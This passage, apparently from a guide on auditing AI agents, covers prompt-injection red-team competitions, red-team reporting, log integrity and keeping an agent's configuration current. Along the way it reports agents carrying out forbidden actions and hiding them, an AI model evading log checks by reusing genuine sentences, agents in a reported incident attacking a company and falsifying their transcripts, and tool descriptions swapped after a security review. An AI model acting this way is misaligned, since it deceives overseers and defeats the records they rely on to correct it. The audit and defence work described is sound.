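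The competition also shows why a report must define what counts as an attempt. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives a success rate of 3.4 percent, but the researchers report an average of 12.7 percent because they calculated rates per user session.

They then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attack per target made models break their policies on 20 to 60 percent of targets. With ten attacks per target, most models failed on nearly all targets. These attacks had all worked at least once before, so the results apply to an attacker who already has a good collection of attacks rather than to a beginner.

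The contest that Muruaga cites was a smaller successor. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the successes against Opus 4.5 came from 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

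Most of these rates understate the evidence against an incapability claim, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it in its final message. A forbidden payment contradicts the company's claim whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of cases but hid it in only about half of those.

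Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and a more skilled group might have succeeded more often. The researchers warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use.

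The researchers also tested whether attacks that succeeded against one model worked on the others. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, but none of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. If a company tests a strong model only with attacks that worked on weaker ones, finding no successful attacks is poor evidence that the model is secure.

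Newer models resist these attacks better. Gray Swan has repeated the competition, most recently in August according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, though that result is still compatible with an attack success rate of about 2 percent. In a more general Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. After a challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that training against such attacks seemed to work, but still advised against deploying an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. A more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

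The competitions mainly test whether models refuse, because the simulated tools carry out what the model requests. The results are strong evidence against a company's claim that its agent "cannot" take an action if the company means that the model would decline, but not if it relies on a payment service that checks every account. Dziemian and colleagues recommend building defences of this kind into the system around the model.

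### What the report has to state

An auditor can judge a failed search only if the report describes it in enough detail. Kaur has published a reporting template, and Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, offer a list of questions for before, during and after an exercise. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that specifications for expert red teams could set the depth of expertise, team size, duration and initial access. For the payments agent, an adequate report might contain these entries:

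| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target version | The model version, instructions, tools and payment rules in use on 1 December 2026 |
| Goal, fixed in advance | £1 or more reaches an unapproved account in the test ledger |
| Scope and exclusions | Invoices, emails and the accounts clerk are in scope; the old supplier portal is not |
| Access | The payment service's code and the agent's permissions and logs, but not the model's weights |
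| Time and budget | Four people, 200 hours in total, £5,000 of computing |
| Skill | Two specialists in payment fraud and two in AI agents, who found three of four planted weaknesses |
| Adaptation | The team saw every refusal and designed new attacks around the defences |
| Attempts | 1,400 attempts in two independent campaigns, with results for each route |
| Failures found | Two forbidden payments on 9 December; the company changed the payment rules, and new attacks on the same weakness failed |

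A red-team report has to identify the settings and safeguards tested as well as the model's name. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance that at least one attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with additional safeguards. A company could truthfully quote the coding result while using the model to operate a graphical interface.

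Excluding the supplier portal would leave a serious gap, because the agent might be able to reach it through a password reset. In experiments described in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), the type of risk named in the team's instructions affected what testers elicited about as much as the choice of model did, so the report should include the instructions or at least describe them closely. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises AI red teams for focusing too narrowly on technical flaws in models. At the payments company, a team that attacks only the model would miss the clerk who pays invoices by hand.

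The team also needs a reliable way to recognise success. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time. An automated judge correctly classifies 80 percent of each system's responses, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so it reports a failure rate of 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other. For payments, the team can avoid this problem by checking the test ledger.

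The auditor also needs to see failures that the company has already fixed and may be tempted to leave out. A fix may stop one attack without removing the weakness behind it, and several serious findings in a short search suggest that more remain. The two payments in the example do not contradict a claim covering the period from 1 January, provided the fix was in place by then and the team attacked it again.

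### How much access testers need

With black-box access, testers can only choose inputs and observe outputs. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to source code, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results.

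Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers cannot try every possible input to an AI system, so they have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying problem. White-box access lets testers search for failures more efficiently, and fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts do not.

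They also point out that black-box testers can't examine a system's parts separately. At the payments company, such testers might see only that no money moved. They could not tell whether the model had declined to make the payment or the payment service had blocked it.

Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. Google argued while lobbying the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They propose reducing the risk of leaks with interfaces that let auditors test a model without copying it, secure sites for audits, and legal duties of confidentiality. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it shows how the actual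 system behaves and carries fewer risks than stronger access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is often not enough.

Deep access can expose gaps even in a leading developer's safeguards. Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe finding such gaps in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a three-week review for the evaluation group METR. They had access to OpenAI's code, documents and staff.

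The access an auditor should insist on depends on the claim. If the payments company relies on the model's refusals or lack of skill, white-box tests would be valuable, but a company that rents its model usually can't provide them. If the payments company relies on a block in the payment service, the testers mainly need the service's code, its settings and a credential for submitting payments directly. The company controls all three, so its model supplier's trade secrets are no reason to withhold them.

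### The charge of theater

Feffer and colleagues reviewed six early red-teaming exercises, five of which each covered models from a single developer, along with more than a hundred research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming involves, who should do it or what to disclose. Participants with little time sometimes kept probing the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release a model, and only half resulted in published examples. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater".

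They still saw value in red-teaming, because in every case it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They recommend defining the threat, the success criteria and the acceptable risk before testing, then reporting the resources used, the findings and the plan for fixing the problems found. Kaur likewise recommends publishing the criteria in advance, so that a company cannot redefine success after seeing the results.

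Companies can answer much of the criticism of red-team reports by reporting how many attempts they made and how many hours they spent. But Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Companies have some reason to withhold details that could help attackers, though this hardly applies to the number of attempts or hours. They can also give the auditor the full findings in confidence and publish a shorter version.

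Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may discourage people from sharing what they know about weaknesses. If every finding counts against the company, its managers have a reason to hire a weaker team or narrow the scope. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that AI red teams adopt a partial solution from conventional cybersecurity, where testers must demonstrate each weakness and explain its risk fairly, and the company must work with them on a remedy. An auditor can encourage this practice by giving more credit for a demanding search that led to five documented and retested fixes than for an undemanding one that found nothing.

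## Activity logs as evidence

A red team attacks a copy of the system for a limited time, so an auditor needs activity logs to find out what the agent does in daily use. These logs record the agent's requests and how other systems responded. They can show what the agent did and which of its attempts a control blocked, but a log without violations doesn't show that the agent was unable to commit one.

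Even to show what happened, a log must be complete and have integrity. It is complete if it includes every relevant action, and it has integrity if nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them. Most techniques for protecting logs deal with integrity, but a claim that something never happened also depends on completeness.

### What a log has to contain

Nian and colleagues derive what the record must contain from the verdict an auditor wants to reach about an action. The verdict has five parts, and each depends on a different property of the record, which they call the five dimensions of auditability.

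| Dimension | Auditor's question | How a payments log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a call to pay_supplier without the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits two refused attempts before a successful one |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It omits the bank account that received the money |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | It names the payment service but not the agent that sent the request |
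| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An engineer can edit entries without leaving a trace |

The first dimension has two measures, because a log can list every action and still be useless. One is the share of relevant actions the log records, and the other is the share of necessary details it records for each action. A log that records every call to pay_supplier but no payees or amounts scores 100 percent on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

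Logs need to record context because the same final action can have very different histories. In one example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, the auditor can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around the policy.

Nian and colleagues also prove that a single unrecorded field can make a policy undecidable. If checking a policy requires a field that is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. For instance, if 2,000 otherwise flawless entries record supplier numbers but no bank accounts, an auditor can't tell from them whether the money went to approved accounts. The payments company has to notice the gap before the period starts, because later analysis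 can't recover information that was never recorded.

The proof covers only rules that software can check mechanically. Deciding whether an agent broke a rule such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer" requires judgment, even when the record is complete.

Checking and recording actions before they run adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested a filter that checks each call and produces a signed record of it. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and for 99 percent of calls it was at most 23.1 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The researchers built the filter themselves and acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

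### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

Protecting a log's integrity usually starts with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, or hash. Changing one character produces a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct other data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The hash of entry i is

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

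where H is the hash function. If someone alters the payee in entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break. But a person who controls the whole log can alter entry 40 and then recompute every later hash, which leaves a chain that looks perfect.

Digital signatures make it harder to alter a log without detection. The logging software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone without the private key can't produce a replacement entry that passes this check. But if the company holds the key, it can still rewrite the log and sign the new version.

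Outside checkpoints address that problem. At regular intervals, the company sends the latest hash and the number of entries to someone it doesn't control, such as the auditor or a timestamping service. If the company later rewrites an entry from before the checkpoint, the new chain won't match the hash the outsider holds.

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes an untrusted logger that must be able to prove to auditors that individual entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. An outside service called a witness can automate part of this checking. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network*, a witness signs a new checkpoint only after verifying that it is consistent with those the witness signed before. Several witnesses together can guard against a split view, in which the logger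 shows one history to the auditor and another to a customer.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested what each layer of protection catches by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contains that entry's hash. Committing to the entries in batches of 100 caught these changes too, but only outside checkpoints exposed a second, internally consistent history. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) similarly reports that checking a signed chain caught altered entries but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

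Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels:

- **Level 0:** Anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- **Level 1:** Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them.
- **Level 2:** A hash chain links the entries.
- **Level 3:** The entries or batches also carry signatures that a third party can verify.

Outside checkpoints don't have a level of their own. If the payments company holds its own signing key, getting regular outside checkpoints should matter more to the auditor than the difference between levels 2 and 3. Signing an old log can't show that it was intact before it was signed.

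A checkpoint shows that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time. Brömme (2026) stresses in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that a checkpoint doesn't show that the record is true or that the software captured everything. A compromised logging system could submit a harmless substitute for the real message, and the substitute would pass every later check.

### Two worlds with the same records

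Zhao and colleagues prove that some records cannot support a claim, no matter how carefully an auditor reads them. In their model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log and may leave actions out, but never invents any. An independent writer, such as a bank, accurately records whatever passes through it. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

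The payments agent might make two approved payments and log both, or it might also pay an unapproved account and leave that payment out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

The same reasoning gives three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent's actions.

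The first is coverage, which means the auditor needs evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. The most direct evidence is an independent record in which every relevant action must appear. If the agent could have committed one more violation without changing any independent record, no sound rule can return "supported". For the payments agent, the bank's statement for account A provides this coverage, since money can't leave the account without appearing there. The auditor should compare the statement with the agent's log to find payments missing from the log and log entries with no matching payment.

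Under the second condition, if a policy requires a person to approve an action, an independent record must link the approval to the details that determine the action's effect. For the payments claim, the entry must include the supplier's bank account. "Supplier 4417 approved" is not enough, because someone may have changed the account afterwards. Zhao and colleagues don't think people must approve every action separately, since doing so may encourage them to approve without looking. One approval can cover a batch if it lists what the batch contains, though even a detailed approval doesn't show what the approver understood.

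The third condition is that the log must be complete as well as intact. If a payment is never logged, the signed entries and their checkpoints still verify. Suppliers often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails, but these can leave out some of what happened.

Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it. One authentic payment with no matching approval in a complete approval record is enough. The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a claim to deserve support. For example, some actions might bypass the independent recorder even when all three are met.

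The two-worlds argument also applies to the claim that an agent cannot perform a prohibited action. If nobody tries to pay an unapproved account, even the bank's records are the same whether the payment service's check is on or off. The auditor needs evidence that differs between those two worlds, such as the service's settings or its response to a test payment.

### One claim about emails in five states

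Zhao and colleagues apply their method to an invented firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before each email went out, a signed-in person must have approved a permission, called a grant, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash.

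Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server records grants, and a mail gateway records every delivery.

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's tool list and approval settings | The March claim is undecidable, because settings don't record any emails |
| B | Three records that agree on one email's recipient and attachment, with an approval four seconds before delivery | This email complies, but the claim still needs every other delivery matched |
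| C | An email to a press address, confirmed in the agent's chat window, with no grant in a complete grant log | The March claim is contradicted |
| D | An email with no grant named in the agent's log, from an hour for which the firm lost the grant log | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed agent log that verifies and lists three emails, and a gateway record of four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

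In state C, a person apparently clicked to confirm the email, but the authorization server issued no grant for it. The verdict doesn't establish whether the person meant to send the email or who is legally responsible.

In state D, the missing grant may never have existed, or it may have been lost with the log. Reporting a policy violation would therefore be a mistake, although losing the log is itself a record-keeping failure. This does not reward a firm for losing inconvenient records, because the firm is making the claim, and an undecidable verdict leaves that claim unsupported.

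State E is the practical version of the two worlds. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had recorded which software sent each message, the auditor could have distinguished these explanations. Zhao and colleagues invented the case as a teaching example and haven't yet tested how well auditors apply the method to real records.

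### False entries in an intact chain

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the gap between a log's integrity and its truth. A harness is the software that runs an agent's model, carries out its tool calls and writes the log. They added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding harness, then modified Aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced.

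The hash chain flagged none of the 28 false records because the harness had introduced the falsehoods before it computed the chain, so there was no later change to detect. A log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

The outside log recorded messages between the harness and the model, the processes the harness started, and the files it changed. Software then compared this log with the harness's own. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the outside log, and had added or altered anything that appeared only in its own.

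The 28 runs were an easy test, because the researchers knew what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting records from 84 new runs. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about added or changed text on the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier set, the checks flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions the researchers had specified in advance. An AI model that knew the rules got past them by reusing genuine sentences from the record. A one-line change stopped this in the next 50 attempts.

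Careful reading of a record was a poor substitute for having a second one. The best AI reader identified 49 percent of altered records and wrongly suspected 5 percent of unaltered ones. Another identified 85 percent but wrongly suspected 42 percent. Human readers deciding by majority vote identified 37 percent of altered records.

Logs can also lose information without any intent to deceive. The logs of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted tool calls in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. When the model requested several calls at once, or one with an invalid input, the harness refused the request without recording it or the refusal. Refused requests are especially relevant to an auditor looking for attempted violations.

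Many agent frameworks may lack records that an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Dai and colleagues used an AI model to review the code of 16 frameworks and found none that kept such a record. A review using a model from another developer led to the same overall conclusion.

An outside log of messages can contain false information. In one experiment, the harness changed failed test results to passes before showing them to the model, so the false results entered the outside log too. A separate record of processes exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failed test. For payments, the equivalent is the bank's record of where the money went, which doesn't depend on the messages the model received.

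The tasks lasted at most seven minutes. The method also relies on the operator of the outside log to be honest. To check this, the researchers compared 708 model calls with copies kept by the model's provider, and all matched.

Logs from a real incident can be incomplete and partly falsified. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. To test whether they had transcripts from all the relevant agents, they sampled 100 messages from a board the agents had used and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and agents had falsified parts of more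 than 7 percent of them.

Such falsification violates Zhao and colleagues' assumption that the audited party omits actions but never invents them. Their results about what records cannot support still hold, because dishonest entries only add to the possible worlds. But the verdict in state C relies partly on the agent's own entry that it sent the email, so an auditor who suspects false entries would want confirmation of the sender from the gateway.

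### Privacy, cost and shared accounts

A log detailed enough for an audit can expose bank details, private emails and trade secrets. Outside checkpoints needn't add to this exposure, because only hashes have to leave the company. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the company encrypts each event with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the other events, but anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it. Brömme recommends choosing what to record by risk, so that external actions and approvals are recorded individually and routine messages in less detail.

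These measures don't remove the conflict entirely. If the payments company blanks out bank accounts to protect its suppliers, it deletes the field that the payments claim depends on, so it has to keep that field and restrict who can see it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established which privacy protections leave enough detail for an audit.

Keeping these logs takes little computing time or storage. The full system tested by Bindschaedler and colleagues took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so records of 2,000 payments would fill about one megabyte. They estimated that checkpoints on a low-cost blockchain network would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, compared with $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, though fees vary. If a company and an auditor already trust each other's arrangements, the company could send the auditor a hash every day instead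 of using a blockchain. Dai and colleagues' outside log needed more space, at 2.78 times the size of the records it checked. These figures don't include the staff time needed to investigate mismatches.

Problems caused by shared accounts are harder to fix afterwards. If the agent and an accounts clerk use the same login, even a complete and accurate log can't show which of them made a payment. Giving each agent its own credential solves this for actions it takes directly. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a component that holds the credentials, signs each permitted call and records which agent made the request, on whose behalf and with what result.

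Separate credentials don't reveal indirect influence. If an email from the agent leads the clerk to pay a false invoice, the payment record correctly names the clerk, even though the payments claim covers that payment. To detect the agent's influence, the auditor has to compare the clerk's payments with the messages the agent sent beforehand. Even a close match in time and content may leave doubt about why the clerk paid.

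### What blocked payments add

Suppose the payment service's log for January to June contains 2,000 accepted payments and 37 rejected requests from the agent to pay unapproved accounts. The bank's statement shows 2,003 payments from account A.

The 37 rejections are evidence that the check was on, because these requests would have become payments if someone had switched it off. A log without any attempts would look the same either way. The rejections also show that the model does not always decline, so the company can't base its claim on the model's refusals.

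The 37 rejected attempts show that the block was operating, but they are weak evidence of its reliability. If the attempts were independent and none of the agent's forbidden requests got through, the 95 percent upper bound on the share that would get through is about 8 percent. All 37 may have come from one fake invoice, which would make the evidence weaker still. The case for the block's reliability therefore has to come mainly from its design.

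The three extra payments on the bank's statement may be ordinary payments by staff, or the agent may have found a way around the payment service. An auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true until other records show who caused the payments and whether anyone had approved the receiving accounts.

| Payment service's log | Bank's statement | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected requests | No forbidden payments | The block worked on those attempts |
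| No rejected requests | No forbidden payments | Nobody tried, or the log omitted the attempts |
| A rejected request | A later payment to the same unapproved account | The claim is contradicted if the agent helped to bring about the payment |
| No matching entry | A payment from account A | Money left by another route or the log is incomplete |

The payment service should number every request it receives, including those it rejects. *HANSARD* (2026) describes how such numbering reveals missing entries, though only for actions that pass through the recorder. The harness also needs to log the requests it refuses, since these never reach the payment service.

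If the log contains no rejections, the auditor can create some. With the company's permission, the auditor could use the agent's credentials to request a £1 payment to an unapproved test account on several unannounced dates. Each request should fail and appear in the log as a rejection. If even one is missing, the auditor can't assume that the agent attempted no prohibited actions in a month without logged rejections. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a similarly strict test of completeness, which compares the calls a receiving system received with the entries in the log and treats any gap as a defect.

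## Whether the agent that was checked is the agent in use

An auditor who tests the payments agent in March tests one model, with one set of instructions and tools, connected to particular systems. The results apply to the agent in June only if nothing relevant has changed. The same condition applies to evidence from permission settings and red-team reports, and most relevant changes don't look like changes to the agent.

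### What fixes an agent's identity

The name of the model isn't enough to identify an agent. At least seven things affect what the payments agent can do, and each can change while the company believes it is running the same agent.

| Part | How it can change without anyone deciding to change the agent |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer moves the same product name to a newer model |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | The prompt includes text from a shared file that another team edits |
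| Tool definitions | The company that runs the tool updates it |
| Permissions | An administrator adds rights to a role that the agent shares with staff |
| Memory | The agent saves notes as it works, perhaps including a false statement from an invoice |
| Approval gates | An approver goes on leave, and a fallback rule approves requests automatically |
| Connected services | Another team upgrades the payment service or gives a connected agent wider rights |

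The model is often the part the company controls least. Lee and colleagues point out that a third party may update a model without notice, so a company can't assume the configuration it assessed will stay the same.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) recommends a signed inventory of an agent's tools, credentials and memory, the systems it acts on, and the rules and guardrails loaded at run time. An outsider can then check the inventory against the identity provider, the credential store and the gateway's configuration.

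Tools seem to change often. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the public registry of Model Context Protocol tool servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51 percent had changed their description, software packages or network address. About 41 percent had changed at least once while keeping every identifier the same, and 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Many of these changes are harmless, since even a reworded description counts, and Kraishan thinks most of the host moves were routine. But neither the registry nor the software using a server can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

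The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so Kraishan could not count the servers that had gained a new function. The software that connects an agent to a tool may also fail to detect a new function. According to *ETDI* (2025), it typically approves a tool once, often by name, and doesn't check the full definition again on later calls. *MCP-38* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this by passing a security review with harmless tool descriptions and then replacing them.

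### A new function in April

Suppose the payments agent passes its audit in March 2027. The company's earlier fixes are in place, so the agent can edit only contact details, and two procurement staff must approve any change to bank details made through the database's staff screens. An outside software vendor hosts the supplier database and runs the update_supplier tool.

In April, the vendor gives the tool a function that copies the supplier's details, including the bank account, from an invoice into the database. The function uses the vendor's own credential, which gives it write access to every field, and its changes bypass the staff screens.

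The agent's permission settings are the same as they were in March, but an outsider can now send a false invoice in the name of an approved supplier. If the agent imports the invoice and pays it, the money goes to the outsider's account. This makes the vendor's tool a confused deputy, which is a program that others can trick into misusing its permissions.

The payments claim expires as soon as anything in its inventory changes, so it expired in April even if no one noticed the change. The auditor's conclusion about March was correct, but a customer who relies on it in May is using an expired claim.

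Some of the March evidence is still good:

| Evidence from March | Its value after the April change |
|---|---|
| Bank statements and logs for January to March | They still show what the agent did in those months |
| Exported permission settings | They are still accurate, but they miss the new function |
| Analysis of effective permissions | The auditor must add the new function and run it again |
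| Refused payments to unapproved accounts | They still show that the payment service compares accounts with the supplier's record, but the agent may now be able to change the record |
| 300 clean test invoices | The company must run new tests, because the model now has an option it lacked in March |
| Tests of the model's hacking skill | They still describe the same model, but a forbidden payment no longer requires that skill |
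| A red team's failed search | It still counts for unaffected routes, but nobody has searched for attacks that use the import |

The auditor can update the analysis of effective permissions by adding one rule: if the agent can pass an invoice to update_supplier, it can set the bank account in a supplier's record. When the auditor runs the procedure again, they find a forbidden payment in the second round, which they could confirm with a £1 test in a copy of the system.

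If the company doesn't discover the change until June, the auditor can compare every new bank account since April with procurement's approvals. A perfect match would show that nobody had used the import to redirect a payment, but it would not show that doing so was impossible.

With a better design, more of the evidence would have remained valid. If the payment service had accepted only bank accounts named in procurement's own approval tokens, the new function could still have altered the supplier's record, but the change would not have redirected any money.

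### Recording what was approved and what ran

Zhao and colleagues say the claim "The deployed agent is the one we documented" needs its own evidence. Each run's record should identify the model, the tool definitions and the version of every control, such as an approval gate, and these should match the versions in force. The auditor can then find the first run that used an unapproved component.

Names are poor identifiers because a tool can change while its name stays the same. The tool was called update_supplier in both March and April. A hash of its full definition would have changed if the vendor had listed the new function there, but not if the vendor had changed only the underlying code. In that case, the company would have depended on a notice from the vendor or on its own tests.

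The company also needs a document that describes the approved agent, and a prominent draft standard omits much of what that document should contain. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) known as AI 300-1, covers only datasets and models. It defines a model as the architecture and parameters, without guardrails that check the model's output. The draft leaves whole AI systems to future work because NIST considers documentation practices for them less mature. Whole systems had been a possible part of the project until NIST proposed the narrower scope, according to a footnote in its *Extended Outline* (2025).

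Zhao and colleagues object that approval gates and execution policies therefore have no defined field. Industry-specific extensions may add fields but can't change the basic templates. Zhao has suggested to NIST that documentation should state what decides whether an action the model requests takes effect. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, has also criticised the scope. It argued that many of the most significant risks come from interactions between components, and that several research frameworks for documenting systems already exist, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 for a revision that may be final.

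The draft is voluntary and concerns public documents, so the payments company can keep a fuller inventory for its auditor. But if it documented only what the templates require, the documents would be the same in March and April, because neither the model nor its training data had changed.

With a full inventory, software can compare the agent with the approved version before letting it run. In a simulation, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* does this for the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt, and refuses to run the agent if anything differs. It checks only once, when a request first arrives, and doesn't examine the machine the agent runs on. It identifies a tool's code by its module and function name, so it would probably miss a change on a vendor's server that kept the same names.

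A full comparison is impossible for some hosted agents because the platform doesn't export all their settings. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) uses the label "not externally verifiable" for a private configuration that nobody can inspect. It advises listing the missing evidence and making no claim of verification.

### Monitoring and retesting

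In continuous control monitoring, software repeats such checks every hour or day instead of once a year. The payments company could compare tool definitions every night, send test payments that should fail, and raise an alert whenever a bank account changes without two approvals. The test payments would not have revealed the problem in April, because the payment service still rejected unapproved accounts and the payments would have kept failing as expected. The alert would have gone off, but only after someone had used the new function.

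Dynamic safety cases extend this idea to the whole argument for a system's safety. According to Lee and colleagues, Cârlan and colleagues proposed linking each safety claim to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, so that developers could revise the argument when the system changed. Their 2024 proposal includes partly automated software to manage these revisions and an example about cyber risk.

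Lee and colleagues turn the idea into a template for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that the update followed a formal process, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the indicators stay within limits set in advance. For the April change, comparing the versions could be falsely reassuring. The testers wrote the March test invoices before the new function existed, so those invoices might never lead the agent to use it, and both versions could get the same score.

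A company also has to decide which changes require new tests. Financial auditors use a practice called benchmarking for this. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing internal controls, an auditor can sometimes rely on an earlier test of an automated control instead of repeating it every year. SAPinsider's *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy* gives three years as a common interval for new baseline tests, with earlier tests after significant configuration changes. Compact's *Benchmarking IT application controls* explains that the approach also requires working controls over program changes and access.

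Benchmarking could suit a fixed rule in the company's own payment service. It is a poor fit for the vendor's tool, because the company's controls over program changes don't cover what the vendor does. Evidence about a model's refusals should lapse with each new model version, since nobody can predict the new model's behavior from the old results.

Some changes require only a partial audit. A new tool function should prompt a new analysis of effective permissions and tests of that function, and a change to the payment service should prompt new attempts at forbidden payments. Memory is harder to handle because it can change with every invoice. The company could limit what the agent saves or test it with a range of saved notes, including false ones.

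Triggers fail if nobody notices the change, so evidence should also have an expiry date, separate from any retesting interval that a certificate sets. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) applies expiry to individual actions. Before an agent can release software, it must present signed results from automated testing, code review and a security scan. Each result is valid only for that request and only until a set time, and the system blocks the release if any result is missing or expired. A payment service could similarly require a recent comparison of the agent with its approved configuration.

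### Attesting to what is running

Signed logs can contain false entries, including false version identifiers. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that if someone replaced the approved model, the software could keep recording the approved model's name and signing each entry correctly.

Remote attestation uses a secure chip to show which software a machine has loaded. The chip holds hashes of the software and signs them with a key that the machine's operator can't extract. A verifier compares the hashes with the approved values. The signed report also includes a random number that the verifier has just chosen, so the operator can't pass off an old report as current.

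Sokolov tried this with a software simulation of such a chip. The verifier accepted a correct report, flagged one in which a different hash represented a replaced model, and rejected an old report as out of date. It also rejected a forged record of the agent's action attached to a genuine report. The experiment shows that the steps work together, but it used no real secure hardware and did not measure an actual model.

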